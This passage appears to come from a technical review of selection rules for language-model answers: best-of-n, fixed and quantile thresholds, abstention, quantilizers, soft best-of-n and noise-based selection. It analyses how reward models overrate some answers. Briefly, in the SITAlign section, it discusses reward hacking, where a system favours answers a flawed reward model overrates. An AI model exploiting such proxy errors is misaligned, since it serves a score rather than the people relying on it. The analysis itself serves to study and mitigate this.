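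Starling-7B has the worst tail excess of the six reward models, yet its scores looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. A light-tailed score distribution therefore doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring answers are good. Gui and colleagues tested this by checking which statistics predict where a smaller n would help. The spread of the highest scores predicted this no better than chance, while tail excess and ordinary ranking accuracy both predicted it very well. In this collection, the reward models with bad tails were also poor at ranking ordinary answers, and four of the six ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly.

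A negative tail excess is still a useful warning because it can show how far to cut the search. Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to choose a smaller n for the flagged pairs, then tested it on the other half. Correctness rose by 9.2 points over best-of-32, about as much as with a softer form of selection. But checking the tail requires labelled answers, which a developer may not have.

The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13 per cent longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid code, to define the requested function and to include a description of what it does. These reward models may be responding to the appearance of careful work, though the comparison can't show what caused the high scores.

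The fault also depends on which model generated the program. Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models also improved results with some base models and harmed results with others. A developer who replaces the base model therefore needs to check the curve again, even if the reward model and threshold stay the same.

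In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues had one base model write 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems and 1,319 school maths problems. Four reward models scored the answers both with and without the question. With the question, none of the eight curves showed a statistically supported decline up to n = 256. Without it, the only clear decline came from Tulu-3 8B on the competition problems, where accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256. The answers in the top 1 per cent of its scores were 5.4 points better than average with the question but 3.1 points worse without it, so a threshold at the top 1 per cent would have gone from helping to doing harm.

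Much of the decline may have come from the original test's unusual format, which presented the answer as if the user had written it, rather than from the missing question. When the researchers replaced the question with a note that it had been left out, and kept the usual format of a user's question followed by an answer, the decline almost disappeared. A similar formatting mistake in a working system would be easy to miss.

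### Direct tests of the two rules

No published experiment appears to compare the plain threshold rule with the max rule by true quality, using the same score, prompts and cap. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) contains the closest test of the threshold rule by itself. Its system returns the first answer that scores high enough on a verifier, a model that estimates whether an answer is correct. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, the threshold rule with about two draws on average was more accurate than majority voting with any number of draws, where voting stopped once one answer led by a set margin. The threshold rule also beat a rule that accepted the first answer with sufficiently short reasoning, by 6 to 13 points at equal average draws. These results show that a good verifier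 can identify a correct answer early, but they don't include a comparison with the max rule.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) uses the same verifier in two settings. In the first, the system waits for all its answers to finish and returns the highest-scoring one. In the second, it generates answers in parallel, stops them all once a candidate's score passes a threshold, and returns the highest-scoring one if none does. The second system can also stop answers partway through their reasoning, so a difference between the settings could not be attributed to the selection rule alone.

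The earlier maths results for BEACON are the closest to a comparison with best-of-n. BEACON was slightly less accurate than best-of-n with the same cap on draws, but more accurate with the same average number of draws. A rising calibration curve would produce this pattern. However, the differences at the same cap were too small to be conclusive, and the results don't test a fixed threshold because BEACON adjusts its standard as scores come in.

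Researchers could make the missing comparison without generating new answers, because the collection that Gui and colleagues used already has 32 scored and checked answers per prompt. They could shuffle each prompt's answers and run both rules on each order. This would give the difference in correctness for every threshold and every cap up to 32, but not for larger caps, where a fault in the top 1 per cent would matter most.

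## Setting the threshold and the risk of false acceptance

A developer who sets a system to stop at the first answer scoring at least 3 assumes that a 3 means about the same thing on every prompt. Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons don't guarantee this, because training fits only the differences between scores on the same prompt. A reward model could add 4 points to every answer about tax law and subtract 2 from every poem, and it would still predict the comparisons just as well. Random shifts like these are unlikely because one network scores all the prompts, but the comparisons don't require scores to be consistent across prompts.

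### Fixed scores and quantiles

Suppose scores on each prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the average differs between prompts. The table shows the effect of a fixed threshold of 3 on three such prompts. The last column gives the score an answer needs to reach the top 10 per cent for its prompt.

| Average score on the prompt | Pass rate at a threshold of 3 | Average draws | KL divergence (nats) | Score at the top 10% |
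|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 6.3 | 1.8 | 3.28 |
| 0 | 0.13% | 741 | 6.6 | 1.28 |
| −1 | 0.003% | 31,600 | 10.4 | 0.28 |

As the average score falls, the pass rate q approaches zero, and the selection pressure on passing answers, 1/q, grows without limit. On the third prompt, answers pass only if they score at least four standard deviations above average. If the reward model ever makes large errors, many of the answers that pass will have passed by mistake.

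A quantile threshold that accepts the top 10 per cent of answers to each prompt takes ten draws on average for every prompt, and makes no answer more than ten times as likely as it is in a single draw. But it always accepts something, so if every answer to a prompt is wrong, it returns one of the least bad. It also needs a sample of scores for each prompt to estimate where the top 10 per cent begins.

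Which threshold is better depends on why the third prompt has a low average, which can't be determined from the scores alone. If the reward model's scale has shifted, an answer scoring 0.28 there may be as good as one scoring 3.28 on the first prompt, and the fixed threshold rejects good answers. If the base model is bad at the task, the fixed threshold correctly rejects nearly everything.

A cap on draws limits how much sampling a fixed threshold can require. With at most 32 draws, the system would find a passing answer to the third prompt about once in 1,000 attempts. Any passing answer would still score in the same extreme range.

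Changing the base model can also shift the scale of reward scores. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared wrong answers to competition maths problems from two Llama 3.1 models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. For 16 of 19 reward models, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each base model so that 90 per cent of its correct answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce.

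### Letting annotators reject every answer

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) gives the scale a fixed zero by letting annotators reject all the answers shown instead of choosing one. The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset already had a label for pairs in which neither answer was valid, but its developers used it only to remove those pairs before training.

In Rho and Lee's model, each answer has a score R, and rejecting everything has a score of 0. If an annotator sees J answers, the probability of choosing answer i is

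exp(Rᵢ)/(1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J))

The 1 in the denominator is exp(0), the term for rejection. When there is only one answer to judge, annotators accept it half of the time if its score is 0 and 73 per cent of the time if its score is 1. Adding a constant to every answer's score would change these probabilities, so the annotators' choices determine where zero is. An answer with a positive score counts as acceptable. The standard can vary between prompts, since annotators may demand more of a factual answer than of a poem, and the score measures how far an answer exceeds the standard for its own prompt.

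Developers often rebalance training data when one label is rare, but doing so here would shift the zero point of the scores. Suppose annotators reject everything in 20 per cent of cases, and a developer resamples the data to raise this to 50 per cent. By Rho and Lee's formula for the resulting bias, every score falls by 1.39, so an answer that 80 per cent of annotators would accept scores 0.

Their stopping rule draws answers in batches:

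1. Draw a batch of answers and score them.
2. Compare the best answer so far with the threshold for the number of answers drawn.
3. If it passes, return it. If not, draw another batch, up to a fixed total.
4. If nothing has passed by then, return the best answer or abstain.

The rule has two versions. The "accelerator" keeps the threshold at 0 to save time. The "guardrail" raises the threshold as draws accumulate to avoid false acceptances, meaning answers that pass but are not acceptable. On a prompt with no acceptable answers, every pass is a false acceptance, so the risk grows with each draw. If the reward model passes 5 per cent of unacceptable answers, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 5 per cent with one draw and 81 per cent with 32.

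To set the guardrail's thresholds, Rho and Lee collected scores on prompts where the base model almost always fails, which in their test meant that at most one of 150 answers scored above 0. They chose each threshold so that, on these prompts, the best of N answers would pass it no more often than a single answer passes 0. The threshold was 0.26 for 4 answers, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32. This method controls the rate of false acceptance at each check but not over the whole search. If mistakes are rare, the formula implies that a search with two checks has an overall rate about 1.5 times the intended one.

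Rho and Lee's experiment was small and used simulated annotators. Gemma 3, with 270 million parameters, wrote continuations of film reviews from the IMDB dataset. A sentiment classifier provided the true scores, and positive text counted as acceptable. The researchers added random noise to these scores to simulate human choices, and trained the reward model on 10,000 of them. The table shows the results with at most 32 draws. (The paper gives 1,000 test prompts, but the counts for each method add up to 2,000.)

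| Method | Passed, acceptable | Passed, unacceptable | Failed, acceptable | Failed, unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold 0 | 1,539 | 210 | 74 | 177 |
| Guardrail, two batches of 16 | 1,053 | 63 | 548 | 336 |
| Accelerator, two batches of 16 | 1,510 | 225 | 73 | 192 |

The guardrail had 70 per cent fewer false acceptances than best-of-32. Rho and Lee do not state how often it would abstain, but the counts imply 44 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for a best-of-32 system that withheld answers scoring below 0. Most of the answers the guardrail withheld were acceptable. Compared with best-of-32, it gives up 486 acceptable answers to avoid 147 unacceptable ones, or 3.3 for each. If abstaining does neither good nor harm, this is worthwhile only when a bad answer does at least 3.3 times as much harm as a good answer does good.

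The improvement may also come from the stricter threshold alone. The experiment did not include a best-of-32 system with the same 0.75 threshold.

By stopping early, the accelerator cut the average time by over 22 per cent, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but it had slightly more false acceptances than best-of-32.

### Why more draws don't make accepted answers more reliable

Suppose that a share p of the base model's answers to a prompt are correct. A share t of the correct answers pass the threshold, and so does a share f of the wrong ones. A draw is correct and passes with probability tp, and is wrong and passes with probability f(1 − p). Among passing answers, the share that are correct is therefore

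tp/(tp + f(1 − p))

After a failed draw, the threshold rule tries again with exactly the same probabilities. An answer that passes on the hundredth draw is therefore as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first, if the prompt is the same. More draws only make it more likely that some answer passes. Iyengar gives the probability of returning a correct answer within N draws, counting abstention as failure. Writing q for the pass rate, tp + f(1 − p), it is

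(tp/q)(1 − (1 − q)ᴺ)

A search that stops at the first answer to pass the threshold may accept a wrong one. If 20 per cent of answers are correct, and every correct answer and 10 per cent of wrong ones pass, the probability that the search accepts a correct answer is 20 per cent with one draw and 58 per cent with up to five. It never exceeds 71 per cent, however many draws are allowed.

Passing the test raises an answer's odds of being correct by a factor of t/f, which is 10 in this example. If the base model is right 80 per cent of the time, the odds rise from 4:1 to 40:1. If it is right 5 per cent of the time, they rise from 1:19 to 10:19, so most answers that pass are still wrong.

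A developer can try to improve t/f by checking each answer several times, but this fails if the checks make the same mistakes. Iyengar tested majority votes of nine calls to judges picked at random from eight language models. On competition maths, voting accepted 53.4 per cent of wrong answers, up from 50.7 with one call, and 95.5 per cent of correct answers, up from 93.1. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting often confirmed the mistake. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine calls reduced false acceptances by a quarter. With 16 candidate answers per question, this raised the share of correct results by 3.3 percentage points.

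A stricter threshold can also improve t/f if the score is still informative at the top of its range. The ROC curve plots t against f as the threshold moves. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that the shape of this curve determines accuracy on each prompt under both the max rule and the threshold rule. In their theory, and in experiments with Qwen and Llama models on two sets of maths problems, the threshold rule was more accurate than the max rule for the same amount of computation. Both rules approached the same accuracy as computation grew, since with enough draws both can select from the very top of the score range. Dorner and colleagues also show that accuracy at low computation generally does not predict accuracy at high computation, because the two depend on different parts of the curve.

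### Why late acceptances are worse

Most systems receive both easy and hard prompts, and the prompts that remain after several rejections are mainly the hard ones. Suppose the base model is right 80 per cent of the time on half of the prompts and 5 per cent of the time on the other half. As before, every correct answer passes and so do 10 per cent of wrong ones. The first draw produces a passing answer for 82 per cent of the easy prompts but only 14.5 per cent of the hard ones.

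| Draw | Hard prompts among those left | Correct answers among those accepted at this draw | Correct so far, per 100 prompts | Wrong so far, per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 42.5 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 83% | 69% | 51.8 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 96% | 47% | 55.0 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 99% | 38% | 56.8 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 35% | 58.1 | 19.0 |

From the third draw onwards, the system adds more wrong answers than correct ones. If the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit of a correct one, the best cap is two draws, even if drawing takes no compute. If the harm is four times the benefit, an accepted answer has to be at least 80 per cent likely to be correct, so the best cap is one draw. If the harm is eight times the benefit, the system should not answer at all.

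*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern on two benchmarks of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. A program was accepted if it passed the benchmark's original unit tests, and counted as correct if it also passed a much larger set of tests. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so a program that also cut off everything after each number's decimal point was accepted.

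To find the best cap on the number of draws, the researchers gave 1 point for accepting a correct program, 0 if no program passed, and a penalty of 0 to 8 points for accepting a wrong one. Each model wrote 200 programs per HumanEval task. With a penalty of 4, the best cap was five draws or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even though the calculation did not penalize extra draws.

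The tasks fell largely into two groups, those a model nearly always solved and those it rarely solved. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues estimated that 58 per cent of tasks were easy, with 87 per cent accuracy, and the rest hard, with 13 per cent. A quarter of wrong programs passed. These figures imply that 84 per cent of programs accepted at the first draw are correct, but only 42 per cent of those accepted at the third. For some models, including the Code Llama and Command families, false acceptances rose much more slowly with the number of draws. For these models, the best cap on draws was much higher when mistakes did little harm. The researchers could not explain the difference.

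Weaker models also had a lower maximum accuracy. For several of them, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single unchecked attempt, so no number of draws could bring them up to that level. Iyengar later used the same programs to measure the share of wrong programs that pass the original HumanEval tests, which rose from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. A stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass, but it writes so few of them that its passing programs are still more likely to be correct.

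### Abstaining and giving up

A run of rejections suggests that the prompt is hard and that the next answer to pass is more likely to be a false acceptance, so the system should raise the threshold or stop. In the theory of search costs, by contrast, a run of low scores can be a reason to lower the threshold.

In the example with easy and hard prompts, a threshold rule with no cap on draws answers every prompt and is right 66 per cent of the time. It uses 85 per cent of its draws on the hard half. When capped at two draws, it abstains if neither passes the threshold, so it answers 62 per cent of prompts and is right on 84 per cent of those it answers. For every 100 prompts, abstaining avoids 24 wrong answers and loses 14 correct ones. The lost answers are gone if the user gets nothing, but many can be recovered if a person or a stronger model takes over the unanswered prompts.

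Abstaining is especially harmful when the system has only one attempt. Iyengar examined an agent that tries to fix real software faults from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. With one attempt per fault, it fixed 32.5 per cent. When it submitted a fix only if a verifier put the probability of success at 0.5 or more, the figure fell to 25.1 per cent, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes. These percentages count only the faults fixed, so they do not reflect the benefit of withholding wrong fixes. Iyengar's planning method, which uses a small set of checked examples to choose a threshold, set no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

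Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, argues for giving up on some prompts even if the test never makes a mistake. When many prompts share a budget, planning one more attempt after k others helps only if the first k fail and the next succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is p(1 − p)ᵏ, which is highest when p = 1/(k + 1). A tenth attempt is therefore most likely to help on prompts that the model solves one time in ten, and it never helps on prompts that the model never solves.

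A fixed threshold gives the most draws to the prompts where answers keep failing. Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing computation among prompts and found at least 13 with rules that gave the hardest prompts the most attempts. One of these rules draws answers until an answer reaches a confidence threshold. Bae tested several such rules that plan attempts in advance, giving them the model's true accuracy on every problem. The best rule achieved at least half of the possible gain over giving every problem the same number of attempts on benchmarks that the model mostly solved, but at most 13 per cent on hard benchmarks.

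A system can give up on the right prompts only if it knows which ones are hopeless. Bae raised the share of maths problems solved by a small model from 14 to 27 per cent, with an average of 16 attempts per problem, by using a related model's past results on the same problems and a test that made no mistakes. Without information about individual problems, no method did better than trying each unsolved problem in turn.

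The gain shrank by about 40 per cent when the test passed 2 per cent of wrong answers, and almost disappeared at 5 per cent. At that rate, a system that makes 16 attempts at an impossible problem has a 56 per cent chance of accepting a wrong answer. Rejecting 20 per cent of correct answers did little harm, because the system could usually find another. Developers who use a threshold to decide when to stop should therefore worry more about false acceptances than false rejections. Bae found that unit tests and proof checkers usually make few enough false acceptances for this use, but most of the learned reward models tested on hard problems barely separated correct answers from wrong ones.

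### Thresholds on some criteria only

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* uses "satisficing" differently. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, at or above set thresholds, rather than stopping at the first acceptable answer. Simon's chooser also had a separate standard for each criterion, but accepted any option that met them all.

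SITAlign writes a single answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It repeats these steps for each token:

1. Take ten candidate tokens from the base model.
2. For each candidate, have a model complete the answer, and score the result on every criterion. This estimates the final reward Q that the token leads to.
3. Calculate a weight λ for each criterion that has a threshold. The weight is zero if the criterion would exceed its threshold anyway, and positive if it needs help to get there.
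4. Pick the next token at random, with probability proportional to the base model's probability multiplied by exp[(Q₁ + λ₂Q₂ + λ₃Q₃ + …)/β].

Here Q₁ is the reward to maximise, and a larger β keeps the choices closer to the base model's. Calculating the exact best weights at every token would take too long, so SITAlign uses an approximate formula.

The thresholds apply to the expected reward, so individual answers can still fall short. If half of the possible answers score −6 for harmlessness and half score −18, the average meets a threshold of −12, but half of the answers fail it. SITAlign also uses the same threshold for every prompt, which assumes a given score means the same thing on each.

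To test SITAlign, the researchers had GPT-4 compare each method's answers with those of a baseline model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3 per cent better than that of MOD, a method that maximises a weighted sum of the rewards. When humour was the criterion that had to meet a threshold, the improvement was about 10 per cent. But MOD scored higher on the criteria with thresholds. It might have done as well as SITAlign on helpfulness if it had given helpfulness more weight, so it is hard to credit the gain to thresholds. Raising SITAlign's harmlessness threshold made answers slightly more harmless at first and then had little further effect, while helpfulness fell.

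The paper leaves open whether this kind of satisficing reduces reward hacking. Once an answer meets the threshold, a higher harmlessness score gives it no further advantage, which should limit the damage from errors at the top of that scale. But SITAlign still maximises the helpfulness score, so it favours answers whose helpfulness the reward model overrates.

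## Rules for scores that cannot be trusted

A threshold determines which answers are acceptable, but not which of them the system should return. Suppose a system draws 64 answers, discards those that score below 3 and returns the highest-scoring answer left. If any answer passes, the system returns the same one it would have returned under the max rule, so the threshold gives no protection against an overrated answer.

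In the robot-control study *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, a control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator predicted how safe each one was and how far it would advance the task. The researchers added random errors, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to the object positions the simulator predicted. They discarded every sequence that looked unsafe in the simulator and chose the remaining one with the best task score. As the number of proposed sequences rose from 5 to 75, the number of decisions that broke a safety constraint rose from 95 to 161, although every chosen sequence had passed the safety test.

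Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* chooses at random among the acceptable options. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and samples from that part in the base model's proportions. If the base model writes one passing answer five times as often as another, the quantilizer also returns it five times as often. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the quantilizer as an error-tolerant framework for software agents. Taylor's example of a dangerous system is one that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

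### A limit on hidden costs

Suppose each answer y does some hidden harm c(y) ≥ 0 that the score does not measure. Taylor proved that, for any such function c, a quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times the base model's.

The proof is short. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model writes y. The quantilizer returns y with probability p(y)/q if y is in the top fraction and never otherwise, so its probability Q(y) is at most p(y)/q. Multiplying by the cost and adding up over all answers gives

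Σ Q(y)c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(y)c(y)

For example, suppose a base model writes database scripts, and one in 10,000 deletes records that cost £50,000 to restore. The hidden cost averages £5 per script. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an average hidden cost of at most £50 per script, which it reaches only if every destructive script scores in the top tenth. A system that always found the highest-scoring script would cost an average of £50,000 per script if that script were destructive.

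No rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected proxy score, for the following reason.

1. The guarantee has to hold for every possible hidden cost, including one that charges 1 for a single answer y and nothing for any other.
2. For that cost, the base model's expected cost is p(y), and the rule's is its probability of returning y. The rule can therefore return y with probability at most p(y)/q.
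3. The highest expected score under this limit comes from giving the top-scoring answer its full allowance, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.
4. The probabilities reach 1 when the answers used make up the top fraction q of the base distribution, which is what a quantilizer samples from. (An answer that straddles the boundary gets whatever probability is left.)

The threshold rule is a quantilizer if its threshold is at the same quantile for every prompt. The first answer to pass is a random draw from the answers that pass, so a rule that stops at the first answer in the top tenth draws from that tenth in the base model's proportions. Taylor's guarantee therefore applies even if a developer built the rule to save computation.

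A threshold at a fixed raw score gives a different guarantee on each prompt. In the earlier example with a threshold of 3, the factor 1/q ranged from 6.3 to 31,600. A cap on draws restores a common limit, because selection can't multiply an answer's frequency by more than the number of draws. For the same reason, the max rule has a limit of n. But a quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit and a higher expected score, so the max rule is never the best way to get this protection if the quantile is known.

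### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee is relative to the base model, so it is useful only if the base model's rate of harm is below what the developer can tolerate. If a developer can tolerate one harmful answer in 1,000 and the base model gives one in 20,000, q has to be at least 0.05. If the base model already gives one in 1,000, the guarantee leaves no room for selection. The actual rate of harm may be much lower than the limit. It stays at the base model's rate if harm is unrelated to the score, and falls below that rate if the reward model already gives harmful answers lower scores.

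The system also needs an accurate estimate of where the top fraction begins. Suppose a developer wants the top tenth and sets the threshold at the highest score among ten test draws. For about one prompt in ten, that score is already in the top 1 per cent, and the system keeps sampling until a draw scores even higher. Averaged over test batches, there is no limit to how much this rule can raise the frequency of the very highest scorers.

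If the threshold is the kth-highest score among m test draws and the system then makes fresh draws, the average factor is m/(k − 1). With 100 test draws, the tenth-highest score gives 11.1 and the eleventh-highest gives exactly 10. A developer can therefore recover the guarantee on average by setting the threshold at the eleventh-highest score instead of the tenth, but this takes 100 test draws, far more than the ten that the search itself needs.

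A method that takes less compute is to draw one batch of n answers and return one of the top k at random. This raises no answer's frequency by more than a factor of n/k, and it doesn't require knowing the quantiles. The table compares it with the other rules, using figures that follow from the densities derived earlier.

| Rule | Average draws | Hidden cost at most | Mean quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
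| Max rule, n = 8 | 8 | 8 times the base model's | 0.889 |
| Random one of the top 4 in 32 | 32 | 8 times | 0.924 |
| Threshold at a known top eighth | 8 | 8 times | 0.938 |
| Max rule, n = 32 | 32 | 32 times | 0.970 |

### How strict to be

If k is the base model's average hidden cost, in the same units as the score, a quantilizer's worst-case payoff is the average score of the passing answers minus k/q. This is the earlier formula for the threshold rule's net payoff, with k in place of the cost of a draw. The hidden cost therefore has the same effect as a cost of k per draw, and the best threshold for the worst case is the reservation value at that cost. If the developer also pays c per draw, the total is k + c per draw.

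With scores on the quantile scale, the best q is √(2k). If k is 0.005, the best q is 0.1, and accepting the top tenth guarantees a payoff of at least 0.90. Returning a random answer guarantees only 0.495. Accepting only the top 1 per cent guarantees the same, because the limit on the hidden cost rises to 0.5. If k is 0.5 or more, returning a random answer gives the best guarantee.

The same calculation applies to the amount by which the score overstates an answer's quality. If the score is too high by 0.005 on average over ordinary answers, counting any understatement as zero, the average true quality of the top tenth is guaranteed to be at least 0.90. This holds wherever the errors fall, so it covers every cause of a falling calibration curve.

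The best rule depends on what the score is assumed to leave out. If no answer can do much hidden harm, maximising is better. For example, when the worst possible hidden loss is 0.02, choosing the answer with the highest score, 1, guarantees a payoff of 0.98, compared with 0.90 for the best quantilizer above.

If the score also ignores large benefits, copying the base model may be safer than any selection. For example, a reward model might not reward a warning that prevents an accident. Suppose one answer in 100 contains such a warning, worth 1,000 points, and another one in 100 does 1,000 points of harm, so the average hidden value is zero. If the harmful answers all score in the top tenth and the warnings don't, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses 100 points on average. Larger benefits and harms could make this loss arbitrarily large while the base model's average stayed at zero. Knowing that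 average therefore guarantees an expected result only for copying the base model.

### Choosing by weighted chance

A quantilizer treats an answer just above the cut as equal to the best one, and an answer just below it as worthless. *Soft best-of-n* has no cut. It draws n answers and returns answer i, with score Rᵢ, with probability

exp(λRᵢ)/(exp(λR₁) + … + exp(λRₙ))

At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the rule approaches the max rule. The developer has to choose both n and λ, and the effect of λ depends on the units of the score. With λ = 5, a lead of one standard deviation makes an answer about 55 times as likely to be chosen if the standard deviation is 0.8, but only 1.04 times as likely if it is 0.0075. Both standard deviations are within the ranges that Jacobson and colleagues found for real reward models.

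Khalaf and colleagues developed a method called HedgeTune to choose these settings. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true quality, which may come from people or from a better but more expensive model. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles and finds the setting at which a small increase in selection stops improving average quality. For the max rule, this means solving

∫₀¹ Q(u)(1 + n ln u)u^(n − 1) du = 0

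For soft best-of-n, it looks for the λ at which a higher quantile no longer goes with higher quality among the answers returned.

Khalaf and colleagues state that average quality under the max rule has at most one turning point as n grows, so solving the equation finds it. This is true if the calibration curve has a single peak but can fail otherwise. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 80th and 95th percentiles of score and those in the top 0.1 per cent. The max rule then returns a good answer 15 per cent of the time at n = 1, 50 per cent at n = 10, 10 per cent at n = 100 and 99 per cent at n = 5,000. A method that looks for one turning point could choose an n near the minimum.

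They also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which picks the number of draws at random and then applies the max rule. It takes a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and adds one, so that there is always at least one draw. The density at quantile u is

(μu + 1)e^(μ(u − 1))

For a given mean quantile, the rule's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible. This improves only slightly on ordinary best-of-n, which was already within 0.002 nats at n = 16. The practical benefit is that μ can take any positive value, so a developer can set an average of 2.5 draws, for example. The rule still returns the highest-scoring answer it draws and makes the very top answers μ + 1 times as likely, so it protects against bad scores only if μ is small enough.

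In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt and made the proxy score wrong only in the top 5 per cent, where higher scores meant lower quality. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10 per cent more true reward than the max rule. In another, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one and used the larger model's scores as true quality. Tuned soft best-of-n reached peak quality and did not decline at larger n, and where the small model was consistently wrong, the best λ was zero. But choosing a smaller n for the max rule also prevented the decline, so the results support checking against true quality more than they support soft selection.

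### Adding noise to the scores

Another way to soften the max rule is to add random noise to each score and return the answer with the highest noisy score. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, do this to protect the people whose preferences trained the reward model. Someone who queries a best-of-n system many times might work out whether a particular comparison was in the training data, because that comparison slightly changes which answers the system returns.

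PrivBoN adds Gumbel noise with scale σ to each score, which gives the same output distribution as soft best-of-n with λ = 1/σ. If one person's data can change any score by at most Δ, setting σ = 2Δ/ε ensures that including or excluding that person changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise.

Some noise also improves the answers, because it makes an overrated one less likely to be selected. If the errors are normally distributed, the max rule's average overestimate keeps growing with n, but under PrivBoN it levels off at the variance of the errors divided by σ. Jain and colleagues calculate that the best noise level for quality is s/√C, where s is the reward model's root-mean-square error. C, the *coverage coefficient*, is the average density ratio of the ideal answer distribution that the system tries to match.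 A large C means that the base model rarely writes the desired answers.

With s = 0.35, C = 2 and Δ = 0.1, privacy requires no more noise than quality does for any ε above about 0.8. When it requires less, the developer should still add the amount that quality requires. But nobody knows C for a real prompt, and the calculation assumes normally distributed errors. The guarantee can also require more than 10,000 candidates. In tests on maths and multiple-choice questions, PrivBoN did not deteriorate as n grew, while best-of-n did. A second method, which doesn't tie the privacy noise to the strength of selection, did as well or better at the same level of privacy.

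### Soft selection in robot control

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* also tests soft selection on a robot arm, where errors have physical consequences. The researchers ran 60 simulated tasks ten times each and compared the max rule with soft best-of-n, using 75 candidates at each decision. They tested noise in object positions and two errors in the simulator's physics, which made the arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. A run counted as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking a safety constraint.

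| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, max rule | Safe completion, best soft setting | Violations, max rule | Violations, best soft setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely and broke a constraint in 10.3 per cent. Soft selection therefore helped only a little. With 600 episodes per result, each completion rate has a 90 per cent interval of more than three points either way, and the table shows the best of four soft settings, chosen after seeing the results. The best sharpness also depended on the simulator's error, ranging from 2 for noisy positions to 16 for a weak arm, so a developer would have to know the error to choose it. The softest setting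 lost most of the benefit of selection.

With an accurate simulator, the max rule reached 49.8 per cent safe completion, less than soft selection achieved with either physics error. Some of soft selection's gain may therefore be unrelated to those errors. The score covers only the next five control steps, so even with an accurate simulator it is an imperfect guide to whether the robot will finish the task.

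The researchers also changed how much safety and task progress counted in the score. On one group of tasks near simulated human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly, going from 30 to 75 candidates had cut safe completion from 82 to 70 per cent. With the new weights, the same increase raised it from 80 to 86 per cent. Across all the held-out test tasks, however, the new weights made little difference when the arm responded too strongly and made results worse when it responded too weakly.

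### Acceptance that rises with the score

InferenceTimePessimism, the rule that *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes, combines a cut-off with weighted chance. *Pessimism* is a principle from reinforcement learning: act as if uncertain rewards were lower than they look. The developer chooses a number β that controls how cautious the rule is, and the system takes these steps:

1. Draw N answers, score them, and find the cut-off t for which the average of max(0, R − t) equals β.
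2. Draw fresh answers one at a time. Reject any with a score of t or less.
3. Accept an answer with a higher score R with probability (R − t)/(R_max − t), where R_max is the highest possible score.
4. If N draws bring no acceptance, return one more draw without scoring it.

The cut-off solves the same equation as the reservation value, with β in place of the cost of a draw. The threshold rule accepts every answer that passes, whereas InferenceTimePessimism almost never accepts one that barely passes, and accepts one halfway between the cut-off and the maximum score half of the time.

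The table compares the four rules when scores are on the quantile scale and no rule makes any answer more than ten times as likely, so all four have the same limit on hidden harm. The exponential weights are those of soft best-of-n with λ = 10 and very many draws.

| Rule | Density at 80th percentile | At 90th | At 95th | At the top | Mean quantile | Average density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
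| Threshold at the top 10% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.950 | 10 |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.02 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 0.933 | 6.7 |
| Max rule, n = 10 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 10 | 0.909 | 5.3 |
| Exponential weights | 1.4 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 10 | 0.900 | 5.0 |

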